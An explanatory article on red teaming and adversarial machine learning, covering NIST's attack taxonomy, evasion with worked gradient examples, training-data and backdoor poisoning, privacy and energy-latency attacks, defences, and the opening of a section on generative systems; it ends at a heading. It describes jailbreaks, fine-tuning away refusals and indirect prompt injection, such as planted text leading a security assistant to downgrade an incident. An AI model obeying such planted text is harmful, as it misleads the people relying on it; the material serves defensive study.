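# Red-teaming frameworks for adversarial machine learning

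## What adversarial machine learning, red teaming and a "framework" are

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems, and of defences against those attacks. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. Published "frameworks" combine the two. Some are schemes for naming and sorting attacks, and others are software that carries attacks out. Security teams use both to look for weaknesses in systems such as spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

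### Trained models, and what an attacker knows about them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It can be written as f(x; θ), where x is an input and θ stands for the parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts θ to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers in a set of example data. During deployment, θ normally stays fixed, and the model receives inputs that were not among the examples. The trained values of θ determine how the model turns x into an output. No programmer writes that rule, and it can be wrong on inputs nobody has tested.

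Suppose a bank runs two such systems. Its fraud classifier takes the details of a card payment (amount, time, merchant, country) and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the bank blocks payments that score above a threshold. This is a predictive system, which outputs a label, a score or a number. The bank's chatbot is a generative system, which outputs new content, in this case text. The system includes the software around the model. If the bank also lets the chatbot look up balances or open a dispute, it has built an agent, which is software that calls a generative model repeatedly and lets it use tools to act. Most recent writing on red teaming concerns chatbots and agents, although Vassilev and colleagues note that predictive systems still dominated industrial use in early 2025.

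Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture (the form of f). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not θ. Vassilev and colleagues admit that the white-box assumption is very strong, but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Even a system's owner does not always have white-box access. The bank's testers can read θ if the bank built its own classifier, but if the chatbot runs on a model rented from an outside developer, they know about as much about that model's internals as the customers do.

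### What makes a failure an attack

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes θ by tampering with the training data or with the parameters directly. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves θ alone and alters x so that the trained model gives the wrong output. Other attackers send queries to learn about θ or the people in the training data. At the bank, a fraud ring might study which payments go through and shape the next one to resemble them (evasion). Or, if the bank retrains its classifier on customers' fraud reports, the ring might leave fraud on accounts it controls unreported, so that those payments enter the next training set as honest ones (poisoning). Attacks on the chatbot use language. A jailbreak is user input meant to make the model produce output that its developer has restricted. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the system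 reads, such as a document that a customer uploads.

Two other kinds of failure can look the same from outside. The classifier can block a customer's honest holiday purchase by mistake, without an attacker. A criminal can also steal an administrator's password and raise the blocking threshold, but this is an ordinary hack that would work equally well on a system without machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave both out of their taxonomy. The field's literature doesn't cover failures that arise without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, and conventional cybersecurity taxonomies already include attacks on the platform under a model.

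Adversarial machine learning has no sharp boundary with ordinary model error or conventional hacking. A model error becomes evasion when a fraudster discovers it and uses it on purpose, even though the model hasn't changed. An intruder who breaks into a data store to plant training examples commits both a hack and a poisoning attack.

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, set a stricter test for when misbehaviour counts as an adversary's success. They require a feasible path for the adversary, a stated threat model (an account of who the attacker is and what they can do), an observable behaviour that the model shapes, and the violation of something the system exists to achieve. Their example is an assistant that summarises security alerts and recommends how serious each one is. Without breaching a server or stealing a password,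 an adversary plants instructions in text that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant follows them, rates a serious incident as minor and fails to pass it to a human analyst. By contrast, a chatbot's rude reply to a harmless question is only a defect. Because the same input can produce different outputs, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to report how often an attack works and under what conditions.

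Testing by attack matters more in machine learning than in some other branches of security. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under certain conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no such information-theoretic proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice. An undiscovered attack may still defeat such a defence, so the system's owner has reason to look for one before an attacker finds it.

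### Red teaming and its neighbours

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, in which a red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security adopted the term, and NIST's security glossary defines a red team as an authorised group that emulates a potential adversary's attack on an organisation to demonstrate the damage such an attack could do and show what works for the defenders. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending these exercises to adversarial machine learning, but raised the still unresolved question of whether the attack surface is too broad for a red team to find most of the serious weaknesses. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few AI specialists without a military or security background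 knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

Penetration testing is the practice closest to red teaming. In one of several definitions under NIST's *penetration testing* entry, evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network, usually by combining weaknesses to gain more access than any single one would give. Penetration testing targets the system's controls, while a red team starts from an adversary and also tests how the defenders respond. A penetration tester at the bank might try to get into the server that hosts the fraud classifier. A red team would play a fraud ring that wants money out, and would go through the server, the classifier or the call-centre staff, whichever failed first. The two overlap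 in practice, since good penetration testing, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe it, also begins from a particular adversary's abilities and aims.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red teaming, by contrast, as dynamic and adversarial. Testers can change their approach in response to the last answer. Red teaming can easily turn into benchmarking. Feffer and colleagues describe an exercise whose organisers published all 38,961 of their attacks to help others test models, and anyone who runs those attacks unchanged on a new model is running a benchmark. Red teams used to report examples of weaknesses but now increasingly report percentages. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming blurs into safety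 benchmarking when one model writes the attacks and another judges the replies.

Quality assurance checks whether a system meets its requirements in the conditions its owner expects, and it needs no adversary. For the fraud classifier, it would measure how much of last month's fraud the model caught and how many honest customers it blocked. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives guidance for this general kind of testing. It applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems and selects tests according to risk. Although red teaming does involve an adversary, official bodies tend to group it with quality assurance. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats it as a subset of AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. ISO/IEC's draft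 specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* includes it among the methods for assessing the quality of text-generating systems.

### The dispute over the word

Official definitions of AI red teaming disagree. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry describes an organised search for weaknesses in an AI system, often carried out under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. CISA describes a third-party evaluation of safety and security. A bank whose staff attack its own chatbot is therefore red teaming only under NIST's definition. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the same wording as NIST. The US government has since rescinded the order, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) records, but NIST still lists the definition.

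Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises and 104 research papers to find out what people mean by red teaming. Some red teams were made up of hand-picked experts, others of crowdworkers, conference visitors or language models. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before the model's release. Methods in the papers ranged from typing prompts by hand to poisoning training data. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming is valuable as a "big-tent idea", but that presenting it as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater". They found their six cases through news stories and public reports, mostly from companies that do not disclose everything, so the survey is better evidence that practices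 vary than of how common each one is.

Later work has not narrowed the meaning of red teaming. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) includes exercises with fewer than 100 participants and others with 1,000 or more. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of outsourcing firms spoke of adversarial simulation to detect technical risks, while a risk manager spoke of testing in advance to keep an AI from outputting harmful content. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* would broaden the term further to mean a critical-thinking exercise about whether a proposed solution suits its problem, with technical testing as only one part.

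In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) propose a more precise definition of AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Three of them, Sinha, Feffer and Heidari, also worked on the 2024 survey, and the proposal seems to address the problem it identified. Their main argument is that intruders attack the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it. Most AI systems consist of models inside many layers of ordinary software, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software, is not emulating a real adversary. They add that cyber red teams already have rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities and mature tools, and have adapted to new technologies before, including cloud services.

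Their evidence that the two communities work apart comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the target for weaknesses or the preparatory stage before an engagement. The review covers only what researchers write up, and commercial teams may well do more than they publish.

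Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. They favour separate centres for disclosing AI vulnerabilities and separate bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). Sinha and colleagues partly agree, because a small code change often fixes an ordinary vulnerability, whereas many well-known AI weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have worked for more than a decade on inputs that fool image classifiers without solving the problem. But Sinha and colleagues answer that security engineers have faced unpatchable flaws before, such as the Spectre weaknesses in modern processors, and have learned to build layers of defence around them.

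This seems right for the bank's fraud ring but less convincing for harms that involve no intruder. A chatbot that gives cruel advice to a distressed customer has broken no security control, and it is unclear which adversary a tester should imitate to discover that behavior. Sinha and colleagues would bring in psychologists for such cases, which helps but moves the work some way from cyber red teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues that AI red teaming lacks a coherent theory and aims mainly to cover everything harmful that a system might do. A cyber red team can demonstrate a weakness by finding one way in. Anyone who commissions a "red team" should find out which of these two jobs is on offer.

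### Four things that go by the name of framework

"Framework" has an even looser meaning. People use it for procedural guides, taxonomies, toolkits and benchmarks, and the bank would need each of them at a different time.

A procedural guide sets out how to plan, run and report a test, and contains no attacks of its own. In April 2025, ISO and IEC registered a project to write one, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, with a scope that runs from definitions and the choice of objectives to the reporting of findings. Feffer and colleagues offer a shorter guide in the form of a set of questions. The questions for before the test cover which version of the model the team will attack, under what threat model, and what would count as success. The next ones cover the team's make-up and resources, and those for after the test cover who may read the report and who must make the repairs.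 Answering them often reveals decisions that nobody has made, such as whether the test of the bank's chatbot covers the tool that looks up balances or only the text of its replies.

A taxonomy names and sorts attacks but does not run them. Besides NIST's, examples include ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, and the lists published by OWASP, a software-security community. The bank's team can use NIST's taxonomy to draw up a checklist of evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for the classifier, and of poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection for the chatbot. The taxonomy also gives each attack an identifier, so the team can write NISTAML.022 in its findings and an outside auditor will know that it means evasion. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the taxonomy, stresses on Cisco's blog that taxonomies improve communication in a field that moves very quickly. The bank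 still has to set its own priorities, because Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, which depends on the use.

A toolkit is software that runs attacks and records the results. ART, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, is mainly for predictive systems, while garak and PyRIT are mainly for generative ones. For the fraud classifier, a toolkit would take payments that the model correctly flags, alter them in ways a real fraudster could, and count how many then score below the threshold. Success is easy to check because the output is a number, but it is harder to check for the chatbot. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), an automated test of a generative system typically uses a model that produces the attacks, the target, and a judge model. The judge is one form of scorer, the part of a toolkit that decides whether an attack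 succeeded. It can misclassify the chatbot's replies, so the bank's count of successful attacks can be wrong too.

A benchmark keeps the test the same so that results are easier to compare. The bank could run one set of altered payments after every retraining to check whether the new classifier performed worse, and could try two developers' chatbots on the same public set of prohibited requests before signing a contract. Chouldechova and colleagues recount that the makers of HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models, urged testers to standardise even the length of the replies. The makers had found that the attack success rate, the share of attacks that count as successful, fell as replies grew longer. But a benchmark includes only the attacks that its makers thought of, and if its cases end up in a later model's training data, that model's score can no longer be fairly compared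 with an earlier model's.

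## How attacks on predictive systems are classified

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack along five dimensions: the type of system (predictive or generative), the life-cycle stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, and knowledge. Their March 2025 edition revises guidelines that NIST first published in January 2024. For predictive systems, the stage is either training or deployment, and knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. The remaining distinctions between attacks depend mostly on the attacker's goal and capabilities.

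An attacker can have one of three goals. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system produce predictions that suit the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. (Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse.) To reach these goals, the attacker draws on six capabilities:

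- training data control, which means inserting or changing some of the training examples
- model control, which means changing the parameters θ
- testing data control, which means changing inputs to the deployed model
- label limit, which means having no say over the labels of the training examples
- source code control, which means changing the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses
- query access, which means sending inputs and receiving labels or confidence scores

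Label limit is an unusual item because it restricts the attacker, who cannot control how examples are labeled. Many attackers face this restriction. For instance, a malware writer can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software labels it as malicious or benign. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction "clean-label".

The attacker's goal and capability together usually determine the class of attack. A fraud ring that controls only its own payments and wants one of them to pass will attempt evasion. If it can also plant examples in the bank's training data, it can try targeted poisoning. The table follows Vassilev and colleagues' scheme for predictive systems.

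| Goal | Capability | Class of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Training data control | Data poisoning (clean-label poisoning under label limit) |
| Availability | Model control | Model poisoning |
| Availability | Query access | Energy-latency attack |
| Integrity | Testing data control | Evasion |
| Integrity | Query access | Black-box evasion |
| Integrity | Training data control | Targeted poisoning (clean-label poisoning under label limit) |
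| Integrity | Training and testing data control | Backdoor poisoning (clean-label backdoor under label limit) |
| Integrity | Source code control | Backdoor poisoning |
| Integrity | Model control | Model poisoning |
| Privacy | Query access | Membership inference, reconstruction, property inference, model extraction |

The four privacy attacks differ in what the attacker wants to learn, but goal and capability do not distinguish them. Black-box evasion differs from ordinary evasion mainly in what the attacker knows.

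### Evasion

Researchers call the altered input in an evasion attack an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find adversarial examples.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, measures how quickly the loss L rises as each input feature increases. Whereas training lowers the loss by changing θ, the attacker raises it by changing x. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. If the change to feature i is ηᵢ, the loss rises by approximately the sum of ηᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ over all the features. Each term is as large as possible when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as the derivative beside it. The best change under this approximation therefore gives

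x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where y is the correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this as the fast gradient sign method.

Suppose the bank's fraud model is a linear classifier with three features, weighted (2, −1, 0.5), and the bank blocks any payment with a positive score. A fraudulent payment with features (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) scores 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the bank blocks it. To raise the loss on this payment, the attacker must lower its score, which means moving each feature against the sign of its weight. Moving each feature by ε = 0.1 changes the features to (0.1, 0.4, 0.3) and the score to 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.15 = −0.05, so the bank lets the payment through.

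The score fell by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. A change of at most ε per feature can move this score by at most 3.5ε, so the attacker needs an ε just above 0.3/3.5 ≈ 0.086 to flip the label. Direction matters too, because only one of the eight ways to move the three features up or down by 0.1 flips the label. Random noise of the same size would usually fail.

More features make the attack easier. If a model has n features and the average size of a weight is m, changing each feature by ε can move the score by εmn. The example has three features with an average weight size of about 1.17. With 300 features of the same average weight size, a change of 0.001 per feature would lower the score by the same 0.35. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that changes too small to see can alter a classifier's answer because images have many thousands of features.

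A logistic regression model, for which the formula is exact, had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised it to 99%, with an ε of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. With the same ε, a maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits. An imperceptible alteration to a photograph, with an ε of 0.007, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

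Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. This explanation, which is less well established than the attack itself, assumes that the network is linear in the region around the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested networks made of many linear pieces, following the path from an original image to its altered version. The path crossed many pieces, and the directions chosen by the gradient-sign method tended to cross more of them than random directions did. These measurements rule out strict linearity around the input, but they may not rule out approximate linearity, because a function made of many pieces can still be nearly straight if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features of the data that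 do not match human perception.

If the network is not linear, the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to what happens further away. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Kurakin and colleagues extended the method to an iterative version. It takes small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

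If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip operation moves it back to that limit. Repeating the step gains nothing on the linear fraud model because the signs of the gradient never change, so two steps of 0.05 end at the same place as one step of 0.1. On a deep network the signs can change along the way, and small steps let the attacker follow those changes. Projected gradient descent generalises the clipping by bringing the input back within the permitted limit after each step, and that limit can also apply to the total (Euclidean) distance.

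These methods set a limit and search for the most damaging change within it. Other attacks search for the smallest change that works, which is 0.086 in the fraud example. DeepFool does this by treating the network as approximately linear, while the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change together with the loss on the attacker's chosen label. A tester should report which kind of attack was used, since showing that the model fails within a limit of 0.1 is different from finding that it fails from 0.086.

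An attacker without access to θ has to estimate the gradient or use a method that doesn't need it. On the fraud model, raising one feature at a time by 0.1 changes the score by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, which reveals all three weights. Score-based attacks on larger models use a similar idea but choose queries more efficiently. Decision-based attacks use only the final label and search along the boundary between two labels. Recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and send the resulting inputs to the real target. This often works because different models learn similar boundaries.

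The mathematics assumes that the attacker can change every feature freely. But a fraudster can choose the amount and time of a payment and cannot move a merchant to another country. If the ring controls only the third feature in the example, it would have to lower that feature from 0.4 to −0.2, which is impossible where features cannot be negative. Vassilev and colleagues report the same problem in network security, where methods developed for images produced traffic that could not exist. In other settings, attackers have more freedom than one might expect. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers.

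Real attackers may not use gradients at all. In a study that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Gradient attacks are therefore better suited to measuring a model's worst-case performance than to imitating the typical attacker.

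### Poisoning

The earliest poisoning attacks targeted availability by trying to make a model so inaccurate that its owner would stop using it. In one attack on a spam filter, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate email. Label flipping, a cruder method, adds mislabeled examples, but these may need to make up a large share of the training set. Because availability attacks lower overall accuracy, the owner can usually detect them by monitoring ordinary performance figures.

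Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the prediction on only a few inputs. An attacker who controls labels can insert several examples that resemble the target, each with the wrong label. The fraud ring that leaves its own fraud unreported does something close to this. Most research concerns the more difficult clean-label case, in which the attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled examples so that the trained model misjudges a different input of the attacker's choice. Subpopulation attacks target a whole group, such as all customers who share certain features.

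In backdoor poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the model responds to a trigger. The first such attack, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

A fourth feature in the fraud model can show the mechanism. This feature, perhaps an unusual entry in a reference field, is 0 in almost every real payment. The ring plants training examples in which it is 1 and the label is "honest". If training then gives the feature a weight of −1, the blocked payment from before scores 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 with the trigger and still scores 0.3 without it. A bank that tests the model on ordinary payments will find nothing wrong, because the feature is 0 in those payments and the poisoned weight has no effect.

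Model poisoning changes θ without altering the training data. It is studied most often in federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send updates to a server, which combines them into one model. A compromised participant can send a malicious update. An attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of the participants to ruin the model's overall accuracy. Installing a backdoor takes fewer, although most backdoors fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly. Model poisoning can also come through the supply chain, when an organisation installs a model or training code that someone else has tampered with. In one demonstration, researchers manipulated only the random choices made during training and reduced accuracy on classes they had selected.

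Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, but they document three cases. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and took it down after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several large campaigns to poison Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious emails would get past it. In the third case, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify that family.

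All three systems kept learning after release from data that outsiders supplied. The attackers needed only patience and a way to contribute data, not access to the developer's computers. Three incidents are too few to show how often poisoning occurs, especially since a successful targeted attack leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged and may never be discovered. But they suggest that the bank should worry more about a classifier it retrains on customer reports than about one trained once on a closed set of records.

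### Attacks on privacy

In membership inference, the attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone in the training set has that disease.

The simplest test works because training lowers the loss on the training examples. The attacker submits a record whose correct label they know, calculates the loss from the model's answer, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. Vassilev and colleagues give the average loss on the training examples as the usual threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.10. If the fraud model gives a record's correct label a probability of 0.98, the loss is −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.02, and the attacker guesses that the record was in the training set. If the probability is 0.70, the loss is about 0.36, and the attacker guesses that the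 record was not in the training set.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, worked out how well membership inference attacks can do. They define a game in which a coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or one from the general population, and the attacker must guess which. The attacker's advantage is the proportion of members correctly called members, minus the proportion of non-members wrongly called members. An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of 0.

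For a classifier whose answers are either right or wrong, one version of the test is to guess "member" whenever the model is right. Yeom and colleagues prove that the advantage of this test equals the generalisation error, which is the gap between the model's error on new data and on its training data. If the fraud model is right on 99% of its training records and 90% of new ones, the advantage is 0.09. The leak is real but weak, because the attacker would also label 90% of non-members as members. Knowing the model's loss on a record, not just whether its answer was right, can help the attacker. In more elaborate attacks, the attacker trains many imitation models (shadow models) to learn how a model treats records it has and has not seen.

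A model that performs equally well on training data and new data can still reveal who was in its training set. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a malicious training algorithm that hides membership information in the model's answers to special queries. In tests on deep image classifiers, a colluding attacker could recover who was in the training set whatever the gap between training and test performance, and the model lost very little accuracy. Overfitting is therefore sufficient for a membership attack but not necessary. A bank that buys its training software from an outside supplier cannot rule out this attack by checking test accuracy.

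Reconstruction attacks recover the content of records. The first ones targeted published statistics. If a bank releases the total balance of ten customers, and then the total for nine of them, subtraction gives the tenth customer's balance. Some attacks on models recover actual training examples, usually with access to the parameters or to most of the other training data. Model inversion produces a typical member of a class, so a face it recovers may resemble a person in the training set without being any of the photographs. In attribute inference, a related attack, the attacker knows part of a record and infers a missing sensitive field.

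In property inference, the attacker learns about the training set as a whole, and might find out what fraction of the bank's fraud cases involved customers of a certain age without identifying anyone. Model extraction targets the model itself. The three queries that revealed the fraud model's weights would also let a competitor copy it. Larger models are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive (NP-hard). These results concern the general problem, and researchers have still recovered information about particular networks through algebra, carefully chosen queries, and measurements of a computer's electromagnetic emissions. Extraction is often a first step, since an attacker with a good copy can use white-box methods to prepare an evasion attack.

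### Energy-latency attacks

Some attacks leave a model's answer correct but increase the time and energy needed to compute it. Many of a neural network's intermediate values are zero, and specialised hardware saves time and energy by skipping them. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes how an attacker can craft an image that produces more non-zero values, which cancels the saving. Researchers call such inputs sponge examples. An attacker can find them without any knowledge of the model by starting with random images and repeatedly selecting and recombining those that take the most time or energy to process. Another method uses gradients and requires full access to the model.

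*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that in the original experiments, these attacks increased energy use and delay roughly 30-fold on white-box language models. A single input to a commercial translation service raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. For the bank, a fraud model that takes seconds per payment would be almost as bad as one that was switched off, and its accuracy figures would still look normal.

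### Where the categories overlap

Vassilev and colleagues draw the three goals as separate circles, with the capabilities around the edge and the attack classes attached to them. Several attacks do not fit neatly into this diagram.

To use a backdoor, the ring must plant the trigger in the training data and later include it in a payment. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. They also list control of the source code as another way to insert a backdoor, though the attacker would still have to present the trigger. A defender can therefore stop the attack at either stage, for example by removing the reference field before payments reach the model. This is harder with a physical trigger. Researchers have poisoned face recognition systems to respond to sunglasses, which anybody can put on.

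Model extraction is classified as a privacy attack even when it reveals nothing about any person. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that conventional cybersecurity would call it a breach of confidentiality, and explain that the field has tended to use "privacy" for both. The label matters when choosing defenses. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, protects against membership inference and reconstruction but not model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model. A bank that adopted it and marked "privacy attacks" as addressed would still be exposed to model extraction.

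Poisoning appears under two goals because attackers can corrupt a spam filter's training data for different purposes. The researchers who filled spam with ordinary words made the filter block legitimate mail, which is an availability attack. The attackers who targeted Gmail wanted their own malicious mail to get through, which is an integrity violation. An investigator who finds the poisoned examples may have to guess which goal the attacker had.

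The identifiers are inconsistent for attacks that fall under more than one heading. Clean-label poisoning is NISTAML.012 under both availability and integrity, but model poisoning is NISTAML.011 under availability, NISTAML.026 under integrity and NISTAML.051 under supply chain attacks. The supply chain heading describes how the attacker gets in rather than a goal. Since June 2025, the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice that the index page listing these numbers contains an error, which a future revision will correct. It is safer to cite each class by both name and number.

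Other attacks do not fit within a single class. The taxonomy places energy-latency attacks under query access and describes them as needing only black-box access, but *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, lists many white-box versions. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) moved the attack to the training stage. An attacker who controls a few of the model's updates can make it use more energy on every later input, and in their experiments this almost eliminated the benefit of the specialised hardware. The attack combines the goal of an energy-latency attack with the capability of a poisoning attack. Vassilev and colleagues also describe research in which the attacker poisons the training data to make property inference, a privacy attack, more effective, yet their index for predictive systems lists no poisoning under privacy.

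The scheme can still serve as a checklist, but its classes are not mutually exclusive, so a count of findings per class can count one attack twice or miss a combination. If the index changes, a test report that states the goal and every capability used will remain easier to understand than one that gives only an identifier.

### Defences and their missing proofs

Vassilev and colleagues list mitigations for most attacks but warn that these defences are largely empirical. Research on evasion supports that warning. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later bypassed thirteen defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Many of those defences had looked strong because their inventors had tested them only against weak or familiar attacks.

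Three defenses against evasion have held up better. One is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a maxout network's error rate under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network still misclassified an example, its average confidence was 81.4%. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, although accuracy improved slightly in this early experiment.

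The other two approaches can prove that certain changes to an input won't alter the model's answer. In the linear example, the score is 0.3 and can move by at most 3.5ε, so no change below 0.085 per feature can get that payment through. Formal verification is meant to provide guarantees of this kind for neural networks, but it takes a lot of computation, scales badly and supports only some mathematical operations. Randomised smoothing adds noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction. It can certify that no change within a certain Euclidean distance will alter the answer, but usually only for some inputs. Neither guarantee would protect the bank against a larger change or a poisoned training set.

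Differential privacy also has a proven guarantee, since Yeom and colleagues show that it limits the membership advantage to e^ε − 1. Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the size of a change to an input. At ε = 0.1 the bound is about 0.105. Above ε ≈ 0.69 it exceeds 1, the highest possible advantage, and so provides no guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues note that later work derived tighter bounds, but that organisations often choose large values of ε to preserve accuracy (the 2020 US Census used 19.61). They recommend that developers also attack their own models to measure how much information leaks in practice.

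Theoretical results show that some attacks are hard to detect. Without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so a bank cannot avoid the problem by placing a detector in front of its fraud model.

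## How attacks on generative systems are classified

For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues keep the five dimensions and three goals of the predictive scheme. They add a fourth goal (misuse enablement) and a new capability (control over the documents and web pages a model reads while running). Most attacks fall into three groups according to how the attacker reaches the model. A user can type to it directly, a third party can plant text where the model will read it, and a supplier or intruder can tamper with the data and components that go into it.

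### A fourth goal and a new capability

In a misuse enablement attack, the attacker tries to get around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on a system's use. For example, a chatbot can write phishing emails, which its developer may want to prevent. This category is rarely needed for predictive systems, since few people could use an output such as a fraud score to harm anyone.

Developers usually add the restrictions late in development. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up abilities the developer wants and others the developer doesn't. Developers then curb harmful output through fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, chosen sets of examples, together with human ratings of the model's answers. Attackers can try to recover what the fine-tuning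 suppressed.

The taxonomy does not specify which uses a developer should forbid. Vassilev and colleagues reason that the same techniques often work against different restrictions, so they can classify an attack that circumvents a restriction without naming the forbidden subject. If a bank forbids its chatbot to recommend shares and a software company forbids its model to write malware, both can record a failure under the same attacker goal, though the consequences differ greatly.

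The generative scheme has four attacker capabilities. Training data control, query access and model control carry over from predictive systems. Query access varies more in generative systems; for example, some services let users adjust how random the output is or see the probability of each token, and both can help an attacker. Many more people have model control, because some developers publish their models' parameters and others let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. Someone with model control can train away the model's refusals, which the taxonomy calls fine-tuning circumvention.

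Resource control is the new capability. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can edit one of those documents can therefore add text to that input. At the bank, that person could be a merchant whose web page the chatbot looks up, even if the merchant has no account there and never opens the chatbot.

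### Instructions and data in one channel

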